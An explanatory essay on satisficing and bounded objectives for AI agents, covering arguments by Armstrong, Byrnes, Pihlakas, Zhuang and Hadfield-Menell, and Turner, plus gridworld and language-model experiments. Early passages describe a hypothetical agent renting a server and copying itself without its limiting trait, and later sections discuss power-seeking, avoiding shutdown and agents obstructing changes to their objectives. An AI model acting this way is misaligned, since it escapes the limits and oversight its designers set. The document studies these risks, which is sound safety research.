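An agent can also build a maximizer instead of becoming one. One commenter on Armstrong's post thought this was the more serious problem, because a satisficer might build a machine to gather resources and leave it running after reaching its target.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, put a similar case to Pihlakas. He imagined an agent that wants exactly 100 clips in a bin but finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It wouldn't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny increase in certainty. But it could rent a server, copy its program there, and delete from the copy the part that makes it lazy. The copy would work without rest to protect the clips.

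The rechecking example shows why the lazy agent would prefer to make a copy. Suppose the agent loses 0.0005 utility from the effort of each check and 0.0002 from the effort of making the copy. If it checks twice itself, it loses 0.001 from effort and another 0.0001 from the remaining chance of error. If it makes the copy, it loses only 0.0002, because the copy can keep checking and the copy's effort doesn't reduce the original's utility.

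Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, and said that homeostasis is necessary but not sufficient for a safe agent. But he disputed that making the copy would be without drawbacks, and he objected to giving a powerful agent only one objective. An agent with several objectives would have to consider the harm that its copy might do to its other objectives. Byrnes had anticipated this reply, arguing that the original could attend to its other needs while the copy built the fortress.

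Who is right depends on what the objectives measure. If each check costs the owner 0.0005 in electricity, that cost is the same whether the agent or its copy makes the check. The agent would then prefer a copy that stops after two checks. If only the agent's own effort counts against checking, the agent can avoid the penalty by delegating. The other objectives also fail to limit the copy if none of them measures its side effects, such as the land the fortress covers.

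Pihlakas added that the main agent would be legally responsible for its copy, and that a properly built copy would respect the original's objectives. These are sensible requirements for a designer, but they restrain the agent only if liability, or harm done by its copies, lowers its own utility. His other reply, which deals better with the fortress, is that nobody needs 100 clips to stay in a bin forever, because authorized people will come and take them away. An agent whose objective is to deliver the clips has nothing left to guard once it has delivered them.

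*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, makes the same case about delegation. It also predicts that if developers penalized an AI for working harder than a problem requires, the AI would learn only a surface habit, which wouldn't last as it became more capable and modified itself. Its reason is that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than "push a little, and don't build anything that pushes harder". The page offers no experiment to support this. It also predicts that companies won't try very hard to build lazy AI, because it is less profitable.

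### Objectives left off the list

If no objective measures a side effect, the agent gives it no weight. Suppose nobody gave the workshop agent an objective for noise. It will run the machines at night if that saves a few cents, even if the noise wakes the neighbors.

In an online discussion, Will Petillo suggested that designers could keep an agent moderate by giving it conflicting goals with diminishing returns. The agent would settle at a balance between the goals, and its behavior would look like satisficing. He acknowledged that the balance would have to suit people and hold outside the agent's training conditions. Jobst Heitzig, who worked with Dima and colleagues on aspiration-based agents, replied that an agent can have any number of conflicting goals and still exploit whatever its utility function ignores.

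Heitzig took his example from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. The person gives a robot an objective that covers only some of them, and the robot gradually changes the world to raise that objective as far as possible.

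Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a listed one.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality.

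Suppose the four levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and none can fall below 0. The total changes as the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement:

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The system helps at first, then undoes its gains, and finally leaves the designer worse off than before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss has no limit if omitted attributes can fall far enough and no attribute can grow or shrink forever while the designer stays equally well off.

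Diminishing returns don't protect the omitted attributes, because the theorem covers any objective that keeps rising with the listed ones. Suppose the system gets utility 1 − exp(−x) from each of revenue and engagement, where x is the level of that attribute. Raising both from 5 to 7.1 adds only 0.012 to its utility, but it still does so because it loses nothing it values. A loss in another listed objective could stop it earlier. If each extra unit of revenue or engagement lowered its utility by 0.0067 through that objective, it would stop at 5 for both, which happens to be the best point for the designer.

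A flat ceiling can help more. Heitzig argued that a system with a modest target would exploit the omitted attributes less. If revenue and engagement need to total only 10, the system can stop at 5 each and leave diversity and well-being at 5. With a target of 14, it needs 7 each, and the designer ends up no better off than at the start. Even with the modest target, the system has no reason to protect diversity or well-being, because levels of 5, 5, 0 and 0 also meet a target of 10.

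A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that a longer list of objectives is more likely to protect what it omits, because anything missing is more likely to depend on something the agent has to keep at a good level. For example, an agent that has to save electricity might run its machines less and so make less noise, even if noise isn't on its list. But in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent can always sacrifice an omitted attribute to gain more of a listed one, so lengthening the list doesn't protect what is still missing. Real objectives probably fall somewhere between these cases.

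Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the robot's objective at regular intervals as the world changes. This can benefit the person even under pessimistic assumptions, but it requires a robot that accepts new objectives. They also consider objectives that refer to the whole state of the world, and see their results as support for research on limiting an agent's impact.

### A penalty for changing the world

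Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose a general penalty for impact, so that designers don't have to list every possible harm. The agent maximizes

U = u − μR,

where u is the utility of its task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact matters. They want u to have a ceiling that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty, while R has no ceiling. Success at the task then can't make up for a very large impact. If u runs from 0 to 1 and μ is 10, the agent would rather do nothing than accept an R above 0.1.

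Impact means a difference from the world in which the agent never started. To make that world possible, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a tiny chance that the signal to switch on the agent fails. They compare the probabilities of various futures with and without the agent. One of their measures uses a list of perhaps billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, and closing numbers from the Shanghai stock exchange. An agent that took over the world would almost certainly disturb some of them. R is the largest change the agent makes to the probability of any combination of these facts.

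Armstrong and Levinstein use probabilities because even harmless actions can have large effects by chance. Suppose an agent makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who then decides a very close election because he had apricots instead of biscuits. They don't want to count this as high impact, since nobody could have foreseen it.

But a penalty on probabilities violates the independence axiom. Suppose the list contains only the winner of an election, and Alice and Bob would each have a 50% chance without the agent. A plan to rig the election for Alice changes both probabilities by 0.5, and so does a plan to rig it for Bob. If the agent tosses a coin to decide whom to help, each candidate still has a 50% chance and R is 0. The agent therefore prefers the coin toss to either plan, although it rigs the election in every case. A longer list would probably include other things that the rigging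 changes, but R would still be a property of the plan and not of the outcome.

This measure also can't exceed 1, because it is a difference between two probabilities. It therefore lacks the unlimited range that Armstrong and Levinstein want for R, and μ has to be well above 1 to prevent the agent from accepting a huge impact to succeed at its task.

Pihlakas would include low impact as another objective with its own set point. If the agent scores the changes in each outcome, it can satisfy the VNM axioms. It would then also count a breakfast that changed an election as a large impact.

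Both approaches penalize building the fortress around the bin. Neither does much to stop the agent from endlessly recounting the clips, since recounting barely changes the world, but that also makes it fairly harmless. The main difficulty is defining impact. Armstrong and Levinstein note that everything an agent does changes the future in some way, and that the penalty must still leave room for useful work. Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed the research several years later in *Low-impact agency* and still called a formal definition elusive.

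### Do satisficers seek power?

An agent that keeps running and controls more resources can bring about more outcomes, including more of the acceptable ones. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that this matters for a wide range of agents, not only maximizers.

Their result applies to agents that are retargetable, meaning that changing their settings, such as their utility function, can redirect them from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. For example, an agent with a setting from 1 to 6 might choose A at setting 1 and B at the other five. An agent that always chooses A isn't retargetable. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to fewer outcomes than staying alive, so a retargetable player stays alive under most settings.

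Suppose the workshop agent is a satisficer with a target of 100 clips, and it can bring about four outcomes. In one it shuts down early, and in the other three it keeps running. The outcomes yield 10, 50, 100 and 150 clips, but which outcome yields which amount depends on the situation. The agent picks at random between the two that reach its target. Early shutdown reaches the target in 12 of the 24 possible assignments of yields to outcomes, and the agent picks it half the time in those cases and never in the rest. Averaged over all 24, the agent shuts down early a quarter of the time. A maximizer would do so equally often, so lowering the target from 150 clips to 100 doesn't make early shutdown more likely.

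This tendency is an average over possible settings, and designers don't choose settings at random. An agent that must leave other people's options open may lose utility by gathering power. A designer could also tell the agent to shut down whenever all its options are good enough, which would make it more like the agent that always chooses A. The result allows for such designs but shows that moderation alone gives no reason to expect them.

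Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents the result as going beyond earlier theorems about optimal agents that can observe everything around them. It covers decision rules from optimal to random, and discusses what agents might learn in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. For real systems, it concludes only that highly retargetable training methods may eventually produce agents that seek power over people.

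### Taking less, or being content with less

Whether an agent that stops after two checks is satisficing depends on why it stops. Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, distinguishes two reasons for knowingly choosing less than the best. A person may want as much of some good as possible but accept less because getting more would mean giving up something else she cares about, which Tucker calls motivated submaximization. Or she may want only a certain amount of the good, purely for its own sake, and choose an option because it provides that amount. Tucker counts only the second case as satisficing.

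The agent that stops after two checks would like more certainty but accepts less to save electricity, so it is a motivated submaximizer. The same is true of an agent that values x clips at 1 − exp(−x), since more clips are always slightly better for it. An agent whose utility stops rising at 100 clips comes closer to satisficing because it doesn't want more than 100, though it still maximizes its chance of reaching that number.

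Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, describes this combination as being a local satisficer but a global maximizer. In Simon's example, $150,000 may be good enough for someone selling a house, but only because waiting for more brings anxiety and lost time. If a buyer offered her a choice between $150,000 and $160,000, she would be irrational to take the lower price, other things being equal.

According to Tucker, most defenses of satisficing support only this kind of trade-off. People may accept less of one good for the sake of their families, to respect somebody's rights, or because they also want another good that they can't compare with it. Sometimes there is no best option, as when a genie offers any amount of well-being and a larger amount is always available. None of these reasons shows that it makes sense to want only enough.

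Critics argue that such an agent never stops when it has done enough. They say that if one option is better than another, we have a reason to choose it and need a competing reason to choose the other. Tucker accepts the first claim but rejects the second. He distinguishes reasons that make a choice appropriate from reasons that make refusing it inappropriate. A person who isn't yet well off may be required to take an improvement that involves no sacrifice. Once she is well off, a further improvement may be worth taking without being required. Tucker uses this distinction only to answer the critics, and concludes that there is currently no good argument for or against satisficing in his sense.

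Tenenbaum bases a positive argument for satisficing on goals that are vague and take a long time to achieve. Somebody who wants to run a marathon needn't have decided exactly when, or exactly how much training a slightly better result is worth. He argues that such a person can't maximize, because her goal doesn't settle all the comparisons that maximizing requires, so she needs a rule for what is good enough. An agent built this way would violate the completeness axiom.

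The agent might also stop checking even when checks are free. An expected-utility maximizer would never do this while a check could still help. But on Tucker's account, being content with less only permits the agent to stop. The agent could just as appropriately check again, or build a copy that never stops checking. The designer would still need a rule that makes the agent choose to stop.

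## What happened when agents were given such objectives?

In small simulated worlds, agents with diminishing returns on each objective have learned to divide their effort sensibly. Standard learning programs and two small language models did much worse with set points, although simple hand-written rules could meet them. Most of these tests come from Pihlakas and a few collaborators, who also proposed the objectives. The tests mainly measure whether an agent follows its objectives, not whether those objectives are safe.

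### Four functions against a threshold

In 2022, Smith and colleagues compared four ways of scoring objectives:

- Exponential loss aversion (ELA) is the function 1 − exp(−x).
- Split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA) uses the same curve for negative levels and ln(x + 1) for positive ones.
- Linear-exponential loss aversion (LELA) is 1 − exp(−x) + x.
- Squared error based alignment (SEBA) counts the task score in direct proportion and squares any shortfall in safety.

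Only ELA has a ceiling on every objective, though the researchers came to prefer SFELLA.

They also tested a plain sum and a threshold method that Peter Vamplew and others had developed. The threshold agent first brings safety up to a required level and only then considers its task.

Each agent practiced each of four tasks 5,000 times, and the researchers ran the whole experiment 100 times. In Breakable Bottles, an agent has to deliver two bottles along a corridor, and may drop one if it carries both at once. Unbreakable Bottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up what it drops. In Doors, a short cut leads through doors that the agent should close behind it. The fourth task is the one with the box that can get stuck in a corner. The researchers judged the agents by a hidden score that penalized lasting side effects. These are the averages during learning:

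| Task | Threshold | SFELLA | ELA | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 1.8 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.1 | 28.0 | 16.4 | 28.8 |
| Doors | 3.9 | 4.4 | −9.3 | −0.5 |
| Box | 10.8 | −10.3 | 5.3 | −15.0 |

SFELLA beat the threshold method on three tasks. In Breakable Bottles, the threshold agent sometimes got stuck after picking up two bottles. It couldn't put one down, and walking risked a breakage that its safety threshold ruled out, so it stopped delivering. SFELLA always gives the task some weight, so it kept learning.

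After training, the two methods tied on the first three tasks. On the box task, the threshold agent scored 40 and SFELLA averaged 4.4. Good runs scored 40 and bad ones −4, so 19 good runs and 81 bad ones would give SFELLA's average. Smith and colleagues claim that SFELLA reached the same optimal performance after learning, but this holds for only three of the four tasks.

ELA, the only function with a ceiling throughout, came last on two tasks, probably because of the unit of measurement. Smith and colleagues designed their functions for scores between about −3 and 3, but these tasks give up to 50 points. In the box task, the task score is 46 for the quick route and 40 for the careful one. ELA's values for these scores differ by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which ordinary computer arithmetic loses when it adds a safety score of normal size. This probably helped ELA on the box task, because the quick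 route's higher task score no longer counted in its favor, but it probably hurt on Doors and Unbreakable Bottles, where the agent had almost no reason to hurry.

SEBA did about as well as the plain sum because the tasks violated one of its assumptions. It requires safety scores of zero or less, but the scores in these tasks measured changes in safety, which are positive when the agent repairs some harm. SEBA squares the scores, so it penalizes a gain of 1 as much as a loss of 1.

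Once the researchers divided the task score by 100, a plain sum could match the curved functions, finishing training within 0.1 points of the best result on all four tasks. SFELLA's advantage was that it needed less tuning. In the original units, SFELLA reached the best result on three tasks, while the plain sum did so on one. The threshold method reached the best result on all four, but its developers had tuned its threshold to those units.

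Smith and colleagues expected SFELLA to handle changes of scale better than the threshold method. During learning, it did significantly better in 10 of the 16 tests that rescaled the task score and worse in five. In the 16 tests that rescaled safety, it did better in about a third and worse in two.

To find out why SFELLA learned quickly, the researchers rounded the numbers it worked with. Rounding safety scores to the nearest whole number lowered its average on Breakable Bottles from 6.6 to 4.1. Rounding to the nearest 100 lowered it to 1.4, below the threshold agent's average. With coarse rounding, a learner can't detect small improvements. A flat ceiling also removes differences above the target, where they may not matter. But an objective that scores 1 for success and 0 for every shortfall, as in Simon's simplest model, gives the learner no sign that it is getting closer to the target.

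### Were these agents following the axioms?

These agents average before applying their functions, so they can violate independence. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas mention an alternative, applying the functions to each step's reward, in their 2021 workshop paper *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*.

The order of scoring and averaging matters a lot when disasters are rare. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of lowering safety to −10 and otherwise leaves it at 0. The average is −1, which ELA and SFELLA both score as −1.72. Scoring each outcome and then averaging gives −2,202. An agent that averages first is therefore much less cautious than its function suggests. It scores this gamble the same as a certain −1, so it isn't averse to risk on a single objective, although the title of the 2022 paper describes its decision-making as risk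 averse.

Of the four tasks, only the two with bottles involve chance. Their scores don't show how an agent that maximized the expected value of these functions would behave.

### Food, water and gold

A second experiment tested balance more directly. It used a foraging task that Rolf had introduced, with a food tile, a water tile and an empty tile between them. Each step on the food tile adds 0.1 food and removes 0.09 water. Each step on the water tile adds 0.02 water and removes 0.018 food. Ignoring small losses on the empty tile, an agent can keep both levels from falling only if it spends between 4.5 and 5.6 steps on the water tile for each step on the food tile.

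Smith and colleagues ran each agent 100 times for 20,000 steps and measured the last 5,000 steps of each run. The agents kept a record of past rewards that gradually faded. An agent with a plain sum settled on one resource. Agents with SFELLA and agents with Rolf's bounded function learned to spend about 5.3 steps at the water for each step at the food. Agents with ELA behaved identically to those with Rolf's function, as expected.

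The researchers then added a gold tile. Visiting it used up food and water, but gold never ran down. They raised the value of each visit from 0.1 to 1.6 and ran each agent 10 times at each value. The agent using Rolf's function visited most often when the value was between 0.2 and 0.4, and less often when gold was worth more. At 1.6, it spent only 40 of the last 5,000 steps on the gold tile. An agent with a ceiling should behave this way, because it needs fewer visits when each one is worth more.

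SFELLA collected 413 more units of gold than Rolf's function at the highest value. It gained almost 100 gold per 1,000 steps while its food and water fell by about 2. Smith and colleagues count this as a success because SFELLA gained a lot of gold for a small loss of food and water. An owner who needed food and water to stay level would prefer the bounded agent.

### Set points on a small map

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduces nine test worlds in which agents look for food, water or coins on a five-by-five grid. Some worlds reward unlimited food. Others penalize both hunger and overeating, add thirst, or put two agents beside a single food tile and reward each for letting the other eat.

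In the 2025 revision, he reported results for three standard learning algorithms. Each trained for about a million steps, with 100 runs per world, and then completed 100 test episodes of 400 steps on maps it hadn't seen. One of them, the deep Q-network (DQN), uses a neural network to estimate the future reward from each action. He also tested the language model GPT-4o mini, but only once per world because of the cost. For comparison, he included an agent that moved at random and one that followed hand-written rules.

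| World | Random | Best DQN | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | 0.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Food with a set point | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Food and water with set points | −181.8 | −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| Set points plus gold and silver | −176.5 | −173.5 | −167.6 | 16.8 |
| Sharing food | −87.5 | −81.8 | 11.4 | 41.5 |

DQN and GPT-4o mini collected unlimited food almost perfectly, but did no better than chance when food had a set point. The other two algorithms did no better on the set points. The task was possible, since hand-written rules could do it. Training and testing DQN on a single fixed map raised its best score on the food set point only to −72.9. GPT-4o mini did much better than the learning algorithms at sharing, but that result comes from one run, so it is weak evidence.

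Pihlakas designed the set points to catch agents that take too much, but judging by the scores, these agents mostly took too little. The random agent earned about 4% of the maximum for unlimited food, so it must rarely have eaten. GPT-4o mini scored slightly lower than the random agent on the food set point, and its score with two needs was exactly twice its score with one. An agent can't eat and drink too much at the same time, because it can only stand on one tile, but it can easily neglect both needs. Low scores here are therefore weak evidence of unlimited maximizing.

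Another world tests sustainable eating, but an agent can score well there just by being slow to find food. Food grows back faster when there is more of it. The random agent took so long to find the food that food had spread across the map, so it scored 9.0, far above the hand-written rules at 0.6.

Averages can also hide rare failures. Pihlakas saw cases in which DQN did notably well in 95% of runs and failed badly in the other 5%.

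### Language models with two targets

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) used a simpler test with no map. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small language models from 2024, chose how much of each resource to consume at every step. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps per task. After every step, it received the current levels and its reward, which fell if a level with a set point rose too high.

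Both models largely succeeded with one set point. With two, both frequently let one level rise far beyond its target. The two levels were independent, so neither model had to sacrifice one to control the other. In one run, GPT-4o mini had already let the second level climb 287 units above its target by step 28. It then began to add more each time:

| Step | Added to first level | Added to second level | Second level above its target |
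|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0 | 15 | 309 |
| 32 | 0 | 20 | 327 |
| 33 | 0 | 25 | 354 |
| 97 | 0 | 315 | 10,342 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | 10,984 |

In another run, the agent behaved correctly for about 40 steps, then let one level climb more than 200 units above its target. No fixed ranking of the two levels explains its behavior both before and after that change.

Another task had two objectives with diminishing returns and a limit of 10 units per step. Without a hint about balance, both models often put everything into one objective. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units evenly at step 4, but by step 11 it was giving all 10 to the first objective. It finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. A hint to balance the objectives helped considerably, but some runs still failed.

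Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often each failure occurred. In an accompanying post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta note that some runs succeeded to the end and that models usually didn't recover once they had gone wrong. They prefer individual logs to averages because failures start at different steps and can favor either objective.

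Their annotated files, which contain only failed runs, give a rough idea of the failure rate. The file for GPT-4o mini with two set points has at least nine sheets, apparently one per run, so at least nine of the ten runs went wrong in some way. Some of the faults are mild, such as needlessly alternating between two actions. Even with an exact count of failures, ten runs would give only an imprecise estimate of the rate. Five failures in ten, for example, are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

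### Why did the models drift?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that language models may have an underlying bias toward maximizing one thing without limit, and that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions. The logs fit the second explanation well. The amounts 15, 20 and 25 follow a regular sequence, as do the divisions that GPT-4o mini chose in a run with the balancing hint: 5–5, 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10. The sequence can't continue past 0–10, and the model repeated that division until the end of the run. Hiding the model's earlier answers from it would help to separate the two explanations, since a real preference for more should persist without them.

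Another of their hypotheses is that developers train language models on plain sums of rewards. An agent that maximizes a plain sum often loses nothing by concentrating on one objective. This could explain neglect in the task with diminishing returns, but it explains less about the set points, where the reward fell as the model consumed more. The experiment didn't vary how the models were trained, so it can't test this hypothesis.

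Whatever the cause, a single run that ends 10,000 units above its target is enough to show that giving a model a bounded objective in its instructions doesn't guarantee bounded behavior. Ten runs of a small model can't show how often larger or newer models would fail. The context window, which holds the text a model can take into account, was still far from full when these failures began. Pihlakas lists testing more language models on the map worlds as the next step.

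### Thresholds for a chatbot's answers

Designers can also apply thresholds from outside the model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) presents SITAlign, a method that maximizes one quality of an answer, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold. SITAlign does this while the model writes, without retraining the model.

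A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. SITAlign samples possible continuations of several candidate tokens to estimate how the finished answer would score on each quality. It then raises the probability of candidates with good estimates, but limits how far the answer can depart from the model's usual style. It gives more weight to qualities that are in danger of falling below their thresholds and none to those comfortably above.

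To choose a threshold for harmlessness, the researchers had a small model answer test questions and scored the answers from −36 to 0 with a separate program. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers that scored at least −12 to be harmless. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* takes this as a sign that pushing the score much higher is unnecessary.

The main measure was how often GPT-4 rated an answer at least as good as the alternative. On helpfulness, SITAlign beat the leading method for combining several qualities by a margin of 22.3% while meeting the harmlessness threshold. When the threshold was for humor instead, the margin was about 10%. Part of this advantage arises because the other method keeps giving up some helpfulness for harmlessness even after an answer is harmless enough. GPT-4 also helped set the threshold, so any blind spot it has affects both the threshold and the ratings.

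SITAlign is only partly a satisficer, since its main objective has no ceiling. Its thresholds also apply to averages over possible continuations, so the rule can violate independence. For example, an even mix of continuations that score −4 and −20 averages −12 and passes, even though the test of harmlessness supports only answers that themselves score at least −12. The method rechecks at every token, so it can often steer away from a bad continuation before the answer is finished.

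### Dangers that nobody has tested yet

None of these experiments let an agent do what critics of satisficing fear most. The box-pushing agent couldn't rewrite its own program, GPT-4o mini couldn't use a copy of itself to guard its food constantly, and no owner tried to change an agent's target during a run. Good scores in these experiments are therefore no evidence that an agent would behave well if these things were possible.

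Pihlakas plans worlds that include some of them. In one, senior agents can change the objectives of junior agents, and the junior agents can obstruct or provoke the change. In another, an agent can create two kinds of helper, one that respects the same limits as the agent and one that maximizes without limit. The agent has to learn to tell them apart and create only the first kind.
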